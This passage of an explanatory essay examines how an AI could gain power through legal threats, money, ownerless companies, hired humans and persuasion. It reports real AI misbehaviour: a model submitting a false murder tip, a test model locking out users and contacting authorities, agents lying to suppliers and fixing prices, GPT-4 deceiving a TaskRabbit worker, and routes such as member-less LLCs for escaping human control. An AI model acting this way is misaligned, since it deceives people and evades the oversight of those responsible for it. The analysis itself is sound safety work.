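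Other plaintiffs sue to silence critics such as journalists and campaigners, rather than for money, and may not care whether they win. Americans call these cases SLAPPs, short for strategic lawsuits against public participation. Molly White's *Thoughts tagged "law"* quotes the media lawyer Anne Champion, who says journalists at small outlets know that defending a case could bankrupt their employer. Even those at larger outlets, she says, don't want to burden themselves or their colleagues with a lawsuit. She adds that the effect is partly unconscious, so a legal threat may change what people write even if nobody sues.

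More than half of US states now have laws against SLAPPs. These typically let a judge throw out a weak case early and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs. This weakens the threat of a lawsuit, because a defendant who expects to get her money back has much less reason to give in.

These precedents show that legal pressure works on ordinary people and businesses, with no conviction and often no trial. Applying it took lawyers, who have limited hours and can lose their licences. An AI could write the letters without either constraint, but somebody would still have to sign and file the lawsuits.

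### What happens when the threats multiply

Yudkowsky's AI threatens "anyone who doesn't comply", which could be many people. Sending more threats takes little effort, but it can make each one less effective.

If an office can pursue 100 complaints a year and picks them at random, each of 200 complaints has a 50 per cent chance of being pursued. With a $50,000 penalty, the expected loss for the person named in each complaint is $25,000. With 10,000 complaints, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the expected loss to $500. With a million, the expected loss is $5. The office still imposes only 100 penalties, worth $5 million in total, however many people the AI reports.

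The AI can partly solve this problem by reporting only the people who refuse. Suppose it threatens 10,000 people, obeying costs $2,000 and reliably ends the threat, and defending oneself is free. Obeying then makes sense if the chance of a $50,000 penalty is above 4 per cent. If the office can pursue 100 cases, the chance is that high when fewer than 2,500 people refuse. Nearly everyone will therefore obey if they expect nearly everyone else to, because the few who refuse are in serious danger, but they can all safely refuse if they expect mass refusal.

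Which of these happens depends a lot on whether the targets know about one another. The AI would benefit if each target felt alone. A newspaper story about the other 9,999 letters might end the scheme. It would also alert the officials, who might well give every complaint from that source the lowest priority.

Lawsuits would still put pressure on people if an AI filed thousands of them, because each defendant would have to respond even if the extra cases slowed the court. The AI would be limited mainly by the need for money and plaintiffs. Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs $405, so 10,000 cases would cost about $4 million before lawyers' fees.

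### Would the courts put up with it?

One early reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that the law isn't a video game and that judges and lawyers would object. They could do so in several ways.

A federal court will only hear a lawsuit from somebody with standing, which roughly means that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury. A private person can't prosecute a federal crime. An AI can't sue in its own name because it lacks legal personhood. Kolt suggests that AI agents might get around this by asking humans to help, and notes that platforms such as Rent-A-Human already let agents hire people for jobs in the physical world. But hiring a stranger doesn't give that person standing. The AI would have to find somebody the target had harmed, such as an underpaid waiter, and offer to support their claim.

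Using the law to make people obey would be easy for an AI in some areas, and some laws let people act on violations without having been harmed by them. The federal False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. New York City pays residents who report idling trucks a quarter of the fine. An AI could make good use of such schemes if it had enough people willing to act for it, but most of its targets won't have committed these violations.

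The requirement of criminal intent protects people who broke a rule without knowing it. Many regulatory crimes lack this requirement, but Trump's order of May 2025 discourages officials from prosecuting those crimes and directs them to focus on people who knew that what they did was unlawful. It also requires every agency to publish a list of its regulatory crimes within a year, and strongly discourages prosecutions for anything missing from the list. The order makes *p* smaller for the kind of obscure violation that Yudkowsky had in mind. But it exempts immigration and national security, doesn't bind the states, and another president could revoke it. The published lists would also make it easier for an AI to find regulatory crimes.

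Threatening to use the law against someone may itself be a crime. Under US federal law, anyone who demands money or anything else of value in return for not reporting a federal offence faces up to a year in prison. In New York, making someone do something by threatening to accuse them of a crime can be criminal coercion, even if no money is involved. A threat to sue carries much less legal risk. American courts are generally reluctant to treat one as extortion, even when the claim is weak, because that would make many ordinary settlement letters crimes.

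These laws would deter an AI's human helpers better than they would deter the AI. Kolt lists possible sanctions for AI agents, including shutting them down and confiscating their assets, but doubts that threatening these sanctions would deter AIs as it deters people. Victims may also keep quiet, because someone who really has evaded tax can't easily take the AI's letter to the police.

Judges can restrict people who abuse the courts. In California, a person who has lost five lawsuits in seven years while acting without a lawyer can be declared a vexatious litigant, and then needs a judge's permission to file another. Such an order would quickly stop one person who filed hundreds of lawsuits for an AI, but it would do little about hundreds of people who filed one each, unless a judge realised that the same system was behind them all. Lawyers who sign baseless claims also risk penalties.

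Another reader thought the scenario might be good news because it would force us to simplify the law. Somebody replied that if humanity could do that, it would have done so already. The number of federal sections creating crimes grew by 36 per cent between 1994 and 2019, which supports that reply. But legislators could reduce the threat without rewriting 175,000 pages of law. They could require a named person to swear to each complaint, or extend the laws against SLAPPs to other kinds of lawsuit.

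Cheap legal help for the targets might do more than any of this. If an AI lawyer cut the cost of a defence from $3,000 to $300, refusing in the earlier example would cost $800, and the target would no longer pay $2,000 to avoid it. The AI could still demand $700, but that is closer to a nuisance than to controlling people through lawsuits. I don't expect cheap legal help to remove all the pressure to comply, though, because a defendant still loses sleep and days of work, and may have trouble selling a house while the case is open.

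### What AI systems have done so far

On the night of 18 July 2026, an AI model gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but didn't mention submitting forms.

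The tip had no effect on the case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that it was marked as spam and never reached the police, who later found it in the website's records. Anthropic didn't discover what had happened until 28 September, more than ten weeks after the tip, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

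Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Others include running commands on outside servers and bypassing restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". It thinks the model in Philadelphia was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but says further analysis may change its view.

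That reading seems right, since the model asked for nothing and stood to gain nothing. The incident does show that an AI can easily send the authorities a false accusation, but also that the message can easily end up in a spam folder. To get the police to act, an AI would have to write a much more convincing tip and probably find a person to put their name to it.

In tests, models have also reported people deliberately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests that put models in invented situations where their users were doing something seriously wrong. When Claude Opus 4 had the necessary tools and was told to act boldly, it often locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one case it wrote to US regulators about faked clinical trial data. This is closer to Yudkowsky's example, because the model found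 a violation and chose to report it. But it went straight to the authorities, whereas an AI seeking leverage would have gone to the user first and offered to keep quiet.

AI-written court papers are already common enough to cause trouble. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of cases in which courts found that someone had relied on AI-invented material, often citations of cases that don't exist. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025, and many of them involved people without a lawyer. The database leaves out competent filings, so it doesn't measure how many AI has written. But its cases show that AI helps people file documents they couldn't have written themselves, which opponents and judges then have to spend time checking. Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, so weak claims will be harder to dismiss at a glance.

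No AI used the law to extort obedience in any of these cases. The Philadelphia model made no demand, the models in Anthropic's tests reported people without trying to bargain, and the court papers served the aims of the people who filed them. The parts of the scheme exist separately, but nobody has yet seen an AI combine them for its own ends.

### Subject, consumer and maker of law

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes three roles AI agents could play in a legal system. Yudkowsky's AI mostly plays one of them.

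An AI agent is in practice a *subject* of law, because its actions can comply with the law or break it. Kolt imagines a start-up whose founder hands the work to a team of agents. One collects data from websites, perhaps against the sites' terms of service, and another writes sales forecasts that may amount to fraud. The agents aren't legal persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for what they do on their own.

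An agent becomes a *consumer* of law when it uses legal tools to pursue its goals. The start-up's agents might sign a contract to buy data, and sue if the seller doesn't deliver. Kolt's examples are ordinary business disputes, but an AI that threatens to sue people who disobey it would be using the same tools. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow the law, but this wouldn't necessarily prevent such threats, because many of them are legal.

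Finally, agents could make and enforce laws. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally, and some US federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. Kolt expects that governments could also use agents to detect tax evasion or issue traffic fines, and might in time let the agents decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

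An AI that runs the office handling complaints would have far more leverage than one that sends them in from outside, which depends on an overworked official picking its complaint from a pile of 10,000. Because it chooses the cases itself, the AI running the office can make the chance of a penalty close to 100 per cent for anyone it selects and close to zero for everyone else. It might also process every complaint. Kolt discusses the possibility of "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities discover and punish even the most minor violations. He worries that this would make civil disobedience impossible, and that people who wanted to challenge a bad law might be punished before they could get a hearing.

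An AI that helps write the rules could write them in its own favor. Kolt gives the example of one that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations because they would make its transactions easier. Many agents will probably be built on the same few models, so the system that drafts a law and the system that interprets it in court could have the same biases.

Kolt is mostly concerned with those who would control such agents, like companies that enforce laws selectively to help their business, or authoritarian governments that want to silence critics. But he also thinks it plausible that, if people lost control of the agents, the agents could direct those powers themselves. He acknowledges that much of this is speculation about systems that don't exist yet. Unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's post, an AI official would need a government to appoint it, and the government could require a person to approve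 every prosecution.

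## Could an AI own property, earn money and hire people?

An AI that used lawsuits as threats would have to pay court fees and find people to sign the papers, and it could do both with money. Offering to pay people is also the most ordinary form of leverage, and most people who accepted would think they had simply found work.

To gain leverage this way, an AI has to earn money, keep it and find people who will do something useful in exchange for it. AI agents have already done a little of each, though nearly always with backing from a person or company.

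### Running a shop

In 2025, Anthropic put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It was good at finding unusual products, but staff talked it into selling some of them, particularly tungsten cubes, at a loss. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In its first report on the experiment, *Project Vend*, Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius".

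Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, including a browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before promising anything.

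Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it added little judgement.

Claudius could not spend money freely, because a person checked every purchase. People also stocked the shelves and stopped it from making illegal deals. When one employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents supported the idea until someone pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures.

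Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated their vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. An AI with money has something people want, but in this case the people had all the leverage.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench. In the original 2025 test, each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and set its own prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, while the one human who tried it finished with $844. But Claude lost money in its worst run, and every model sometimes stopped acting coherently. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and tried to report the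 continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A smaller Claude model threatened a supplier with legal action over a supposedly missing order.

A harder version lasts for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, though Andon Labs thought a good strategy could make around $63,000. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, lied to suppliers, and arranged with competing agents to fix prices. The customers were simulated, and the model may well have realised that, but its behaviour shows that an agent told only to make money can turn to deception without anyone suggesting it.

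Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. An agent named Luna, also built on Claude, manages it. *World's first AI store manager*, an episode from the broadcaster Kim Komando, reports that Luna started with $100,000, used it to take on a lease and hire staff, and haggled with suppliers. A visitor in September found no customers, and the shop was losing money fast.

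Many shops fail in their first year, and Andon Labs may not be trying very hard to make this one succeed. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) calls it a store with no clear purpose except to market the company. If so, its losses are an advertising cost and weak evidence of how well an AI could run a business that people needed.

### Doing other people's work

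An AI should be better suited to selling office work over the internet than to running a shop, which involves a lot of physical work such as moving boxes.

The research group Epoch AI has tested this on its own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gives models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade a person's. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

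Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra again got 65 per cent. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

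Epoch's standard is high, and many people earn a living without meeting it. An AI selling reports four-fifths as good as an expert's, for a tenth of the price, would probably find buyers. It would have more trouble keeping a client who relied on it to notice its own mistakes. The results suggest that an AI could earn some money today but would struggle to run a serious professional firm without people checking its work.

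An AI could also steal money. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, far more than any shop run by an AI is likely to make. But investigators can follow stolen cryptocurrency from one account to the next, so a thief may find it hard to spend.

### Holding money without being a person

Legal personhood lets an entity own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies have it but AI systems don't, so whatever Claudius earned belonged to the companies running the experiment.

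An AI can most easily control property through a person who agrees to own it on the AI's behalf. The owner opens the bank account and signs the contracts, while the AI decides what to buy. Many people already have a similar arrangement with software that manages their investments. But the AI's position is weak, because the owner can change his mind, run off with the money or go to prison, and the AI can't sue him.

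Cryptocurrency gives an AI more independence. Spending bitcoin requires only the private key, a long secret number, and the network doesn't check whether a person or a program is using it. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, pointed out that a program could therefore run its own business. It might charge customers bitcoin to store backup copies of their files and use the proceeds to pay for its own computers. Bayern thought this would soon be a fairly minor engineering problem.

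A chatbot called Truth Terminal came close to owning property in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and admirers later gave it a joke cryptocurrency that it had been promoting on X. Its holdings were soon worth more than a million dollars on paper. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet, so the chatbot could not spend the money on its own.

An AI that held the key to its own cryptocurrency wallet could lose the funds to anyone who got into the computer where it kept the key. Most landlords and wholesalers also want to be paid by bank transfer. Firms that exchange cryptocurrency for dollars generally have to verify their customers' identities, so the AI would still need a person or a company to act for it.

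### A company with nobody in charge

More surprisingly, Bayern suggested that American law might let software control a company with no human owners. He meant a limited liability company, or LLC, a common type of firm whose owners, called members, usually aren't personally responsible for its debts.

In Bayern's scheme, someone sets up an LLC with an agreement that commits it to act on a program's decisions, and then leaves the company. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the 90-day rule isn't on the statute's list of rules that founders can't override, so Bayern concluded that the agreement could drop it and the company could continue indefinitely without members. The program would control a legal person without becoming one, and could use the company's rights to own property, open a bank account or hire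 a lawyer. The founder would need only one state to allow this, because American courts generally decide matters of a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that an LLC without members can exist only briefly under both the model statute and New York law. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) also found Bayern's reading questionable, but thought another of Bayern's methods would work. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, although no human belongs to either.

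LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, was alarmed by this. He used the term "algorithmic entity" for a company in which a program makes the decisions without human involvement and humans can no longer modify the program. Neither Claudius nor Luna meets that definition. He feared such companies would do best at crime, because nobody can put a program in prison, and that a company name would hide the program behind it. He also thought governments would be slow to respond, because they compete to attract companies. In 2005, more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue came from selling company charters.

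When LoPucki was writing, most American states didn't ask who owned a new company. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring many companies to report their owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so LoPucki's complaint is still largely valid. Bayern remained confident that the scheme works. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern* (2021), he said such companies would be very hard for regulators to prevent, because there are so many jurisdictions and ways to build one.

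That confidence may be misplaced, because the argument depends on gaps in the wording of statutes. A judge faced with a real ownerless company might well decide that legislators never meant to allow it. Bayern also acknowledges that an LLC doesn't shield people from liability for their own negligence. A programmer who released a dangerous system could still be sued, and a judge could order the system's private keys seized.

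A company with one inattentive owner who approves whatever the software recommends would serve an AI nearly as well as a company without humans, and it would look normal to a bank. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues (2026) propose a legal form for this kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run but humans would own, so that a court could trace each action to somebody. They hope that AIs with similar goals would group together in the same A-corp, and that each company would then respond sensibly to the threat of being sued. This would make AI-run businesses easier to find, but it would also make them routine.

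### States that rule out AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its law, tracked in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

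Other attempts have stalled or are at an early stage. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on it after 21 April. Missouri, South Carolina and Washington have had similar bills. In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and can't be used to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

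The sponsors mainly worry about companies that blame their software when something goes wrong. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop them from shifting "accidents onto the AI". These laws should help with that, but they do little about an AI that controls a company. In Bayern's scheme the LLC is the legal person, and it remains one however the state classifies the software inside it. Tennessee lets an LLC manage itself through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Utah and Wyoming have comparable laws, according to *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, an online forum post.

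The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill introduced in the 2025–26 session, would void any appointment of an AI as a company's officer, director or manager. It would also bar AIs from owning financial accounts or digital assets. Anything an AI earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and its owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused.

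If the bill passed, it would make Bayern's scheme much riskier in Ohio. But a human director could still follow all of an AI's advice, and an AI could still use a company formed in another state. Making a person the legal owner of a cryptocurrency wallet also would not give them its key. The bill would probably work best against careless businesses, which have an address and assets to lose, and worst against an AI that had already escaped its owner's control.

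### Hiring

The best-known case of an AI recruiting a human is from early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center team that later became METR was testing GPT-4 before its release. The team wanted to see whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. In reasoning that the testers could see, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

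A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser, because GPT-4 couldn't use one itself. People often leave this out and describe an AI that escaped onto the internet and hired someone. GPT-4 did come up with the lie, and although the lie was simple, it worked on someone who already suspected the truth.

Today an agent may not have to lie to hire someone. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets people advertise their skills, location and hourly rate to AI agents, which can book them directly. Anyone who signs up knows that the client may be a machine. When Reece Rogers of Wired tried it that month, the agents' requests were mostly for him to promote AI start-ups. It can be hard to tell whether an agent on such a site is acting on its own initiative or passing on a request from a person who wants publicity.

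Andon Market provides a clearer case, since Luna manages its staff day to day. In August 2026 the store fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

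The threat of dismissal is leverage, but Luna had it only because Andon Labs lent it. A human manager would probably have acted long before the seventeenth late arrival. Claudius had no such backing when it once tried to hire someone. After hearing about thefts from its fridge, it asked an employee to become its security officer and began negotiating his pay. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and backed down when a colleague said it had no authority to employ anyone.

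An AI also has to check whether people have done the work. Bayern imagines software that pays someone for restocking a vending machine after verifying that they have done so. Verification is easy if the machine counts its own cans. For many jobs, though, an AI would have only a photograph and the worker's word, and people who enjoyed emptying Claudius's fridge might also charge an absent employer for work they hadn't done.

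### Workers who don't know what the job is for

An employer can hide the purpose of a job by dividing it up. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, kept the needles on rows of dials in the right range. They were enriching uranium, but each saw only her own dials, and most learned what the work was for only when the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. An AI could likewise hire one person to rent a room, another to receive a delivery and a third to connect some cables, without telling any of them the purpose. It wouldn't need guards or a fence to keep the secret, because the three would never meet.

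Splitting a job among several people also makes it more likely to fail. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a plan has ten parts, each assigned to one worker who has a 90 per cent chance of doing it properly. All ten parts succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. Hiring two people for each part raises that to about 90 per cent, if one good worker is enough. But if every worker has a 2 per cent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the plan, doubling the workforce from 10 to 20 raises the chance of a report from 18 to 33 per cent. An AI could accept these odds more easily for a harmless job, such as setting up a server, than for one that would bring in the police if reported.

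People who honestly don't know that a job is part of a crime usually can't be convicted of it, because they lack criminal intent. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said the men who recruited them had described it as a prank for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charge against one woman, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Both went home in 2019.

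Ignorance is no defence if the worker chose it. The US Supreme Court has held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid finding out. Someone who takes $500 to carry a sealed box for a stranger, and deliberately doesn't ask what's inside, may be guilty even though nobody told him, so workers have a reason to ask questions.

When the worker is innocent, the law normally holds whoever used them responsible. If an AI used them, its owner or developer may be liable, and Ohio's bill would make this explicit. But the owner or developer may not have known what the AI was doing, so in the worst case many people would take part in a serious crime without any of them being guilty.

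### Can money buy results?

A billion dollars might not give an AI enormous power. Some people who have tried to spend large sums well think money is less useful than it seems. John Wentworth's 2020 essay *What Money Cannot Buy* gives the example of King Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, an English farmer named Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and sons from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could easily have paid for Jesty's services, but he had no way to tell Jesty from all the other people who would have offered him a cure.

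Even billionaires struggle to recognise experts in fields they don't know well, and a large budget attracts people who are good at sounding like experts. Hiring excellent people may not be enough either. Meta's virtual-reality division has some of the best engineers in the industry, but it has lost more than $70 billion since 2020, and most people still don't want to spend their time in a headset.

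How much this would limit an AI depends on what it wants to buy. Money works very well for buying things that are easy to describe and check, such as a month's rent or a rack of computers. A capable AI might need little else, because it could do the skilled work itself and pay people mainly for physical work and signatures. It might also judge experts better than a billionaire could, since it would know something about every field. If so, the objection is much weaker for an AI than for a rich human.

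Models don't have this advantage yet. In Epoch's tests, they preferred their own output to better work by humans. An AI with this bias would be a poor judge of the people it hired. It might pay an expert for a report, then replace it with a worse one of its own.

### Competition

An AI also has to keep competition from lowering its profits. Suppose a report is worth $100 to a customer and costs an AI $2 in computing. If only one AI can write such reports, it can charge nearly $100 and keep about $98. If thousands can, they undercut one another until the price is close to $2, and customers get almost all of the benefit. An AI built on a publicly available model has an even more basic problem, because its customers can rent the same model themselves.

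Financial trading has similar limits. The Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, has perhaps the best long-term record in trading. It returned an average of about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, an AI that began with Luna's $100,000 would take a little over 18 years to reach $1 billion. Renaissance also kept the fund to around $10 billion, because larger trades would have moved prices against it. An AI that found a better method might make money faster for a while, but other traders would notice the price movements and look for the cause.

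Competition protects people much less from an AI that is far ahead of all the others, because its rivals can't copy what it does. Competition also doesn't prevent an AI from earning an ordinary income, which would be enough for some purposes. Luna's starting budget would pay 1,000 people $100 each, and the worker on TaskRabbit solved GPT-4's puzzle for much less. The same budget would cover only a small part of the cost of a chip factory or a national election campaign, where an AI would be bidding against companies and governments that have billions to spend.

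## How well can AI change minds and win loyalty?

People who help an AI for money will usually stop when the payments end, but someone it has persuaded may keep helping without pay and may believe the idea was entirely their own.

Changing someone's belief, getting them to act and winning their loyalty are different things. A smoker can accept that cigarettes will probably kill him and keep smoking. A shopper may sign a petition without being persuaded by it, just to get past the person collecting signatures. Loyalty requires more, because a loyal person keeps taking someone's side when doing so hurts them and nobody is there to argue the case. An AI that needs allies therefore has a harder task than one that only needs a signature on a lease. Researchers have run many experiments on beliefs, a few on actions and hardly any on loyalty.

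### Changing beliefs

The largest experiments come from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults how much they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which was told to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. Across three studies, the researchers collected nearly 77,000 responses on 707 issues.

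The average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

People have firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies, and the effects on votes are smaller. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that roughly a third of the increase lasted a month. The chatbots had the largest effect on people who started out on the other side. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. *AI chatbots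 are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at about four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020.

Lin's team found larger effects in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* gives an estimate from David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the British one. About one respondent in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention. These are survey answers, and nobody checked how the respondents actually voted.

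### Against people who were trying to win

Until recently, it was unclear whether chatbots were more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbots did better in some earlier comparisons and people did better in others, and that differences in context explained much of this variation. In many of these comparisons, the human persuaders also had little reason to try hard.

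*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; first circulated with Philipp Schoenegger as lead author) tested persuasion with money at stake. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers to questions with two options. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing, which was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same task. When the aim was to mislead, quiz takers followed Claude on 46 questions in 100 and the human persuaders on 35. When the aim was to help, the figures were 89 and 85. Choosing an answer with money at stake goes slightly beyond holding a belief, but falls well short of taking action in the outside world.

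Claude's influence also weakened over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. People will soon stop trusting an adviser that misleads them half the time, but they might trust one for years if it misled them only once in a thousand answers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with much stronger human persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and let them choose the issues. The debaters spent about eight hours each on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for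 coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, the AI still moved opinion about 4 points further than they did.

Of every 100 people who began by opposing the position their partner argued for, 48 supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 after talking to a human, depending on the group. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, but that would have happened whether they talked to an AI or a human, so it can't explain the gap.

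Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

How much this fading matters depends on how long the persuader needs the effect to last. A campaign that talks to voters in March loses most of the benefit by November, but an AI that wants a technician to plug in a cable only needs the technician to stay convinced for a few minutes.

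### What makes the chatbots persuasive

The best-supported explanation is rather dull. Chatbots persuade people by giving them a great many reasons.

In the 2025 British study, models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling was less effective, and appealing to a person's moral values did worse than giving the model no strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

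Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in their debating experiments by holding the AI to the debaters' speed and length. The AI normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. This is good evidence that its advantage lay in how much it could say, and it suggests that the advantage would be smaller where the other person won't read 300 words at a time, such as in a text message to a busy landlord.

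An AI's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check more than 466,000 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to pack in information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting tuned for persuasion would move opinion by 16 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

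Lying does not seem to make AI more persuasive. Telling a model to make things up produced slightly more false claims and no detectable gain in persuasion. False claims seem to be a by-product of how much the models say. Listeners are poor at noticing them. In the debating experiments, whether people felt they had been lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Arguments built on accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out, as Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

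Post-training also makes a large difference to how persuasive a language model is. In this stage, companies take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it further to shape how it behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o thought to differ only in post-training, and one was 3.5 points more persuasive. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only about 3.2 points.

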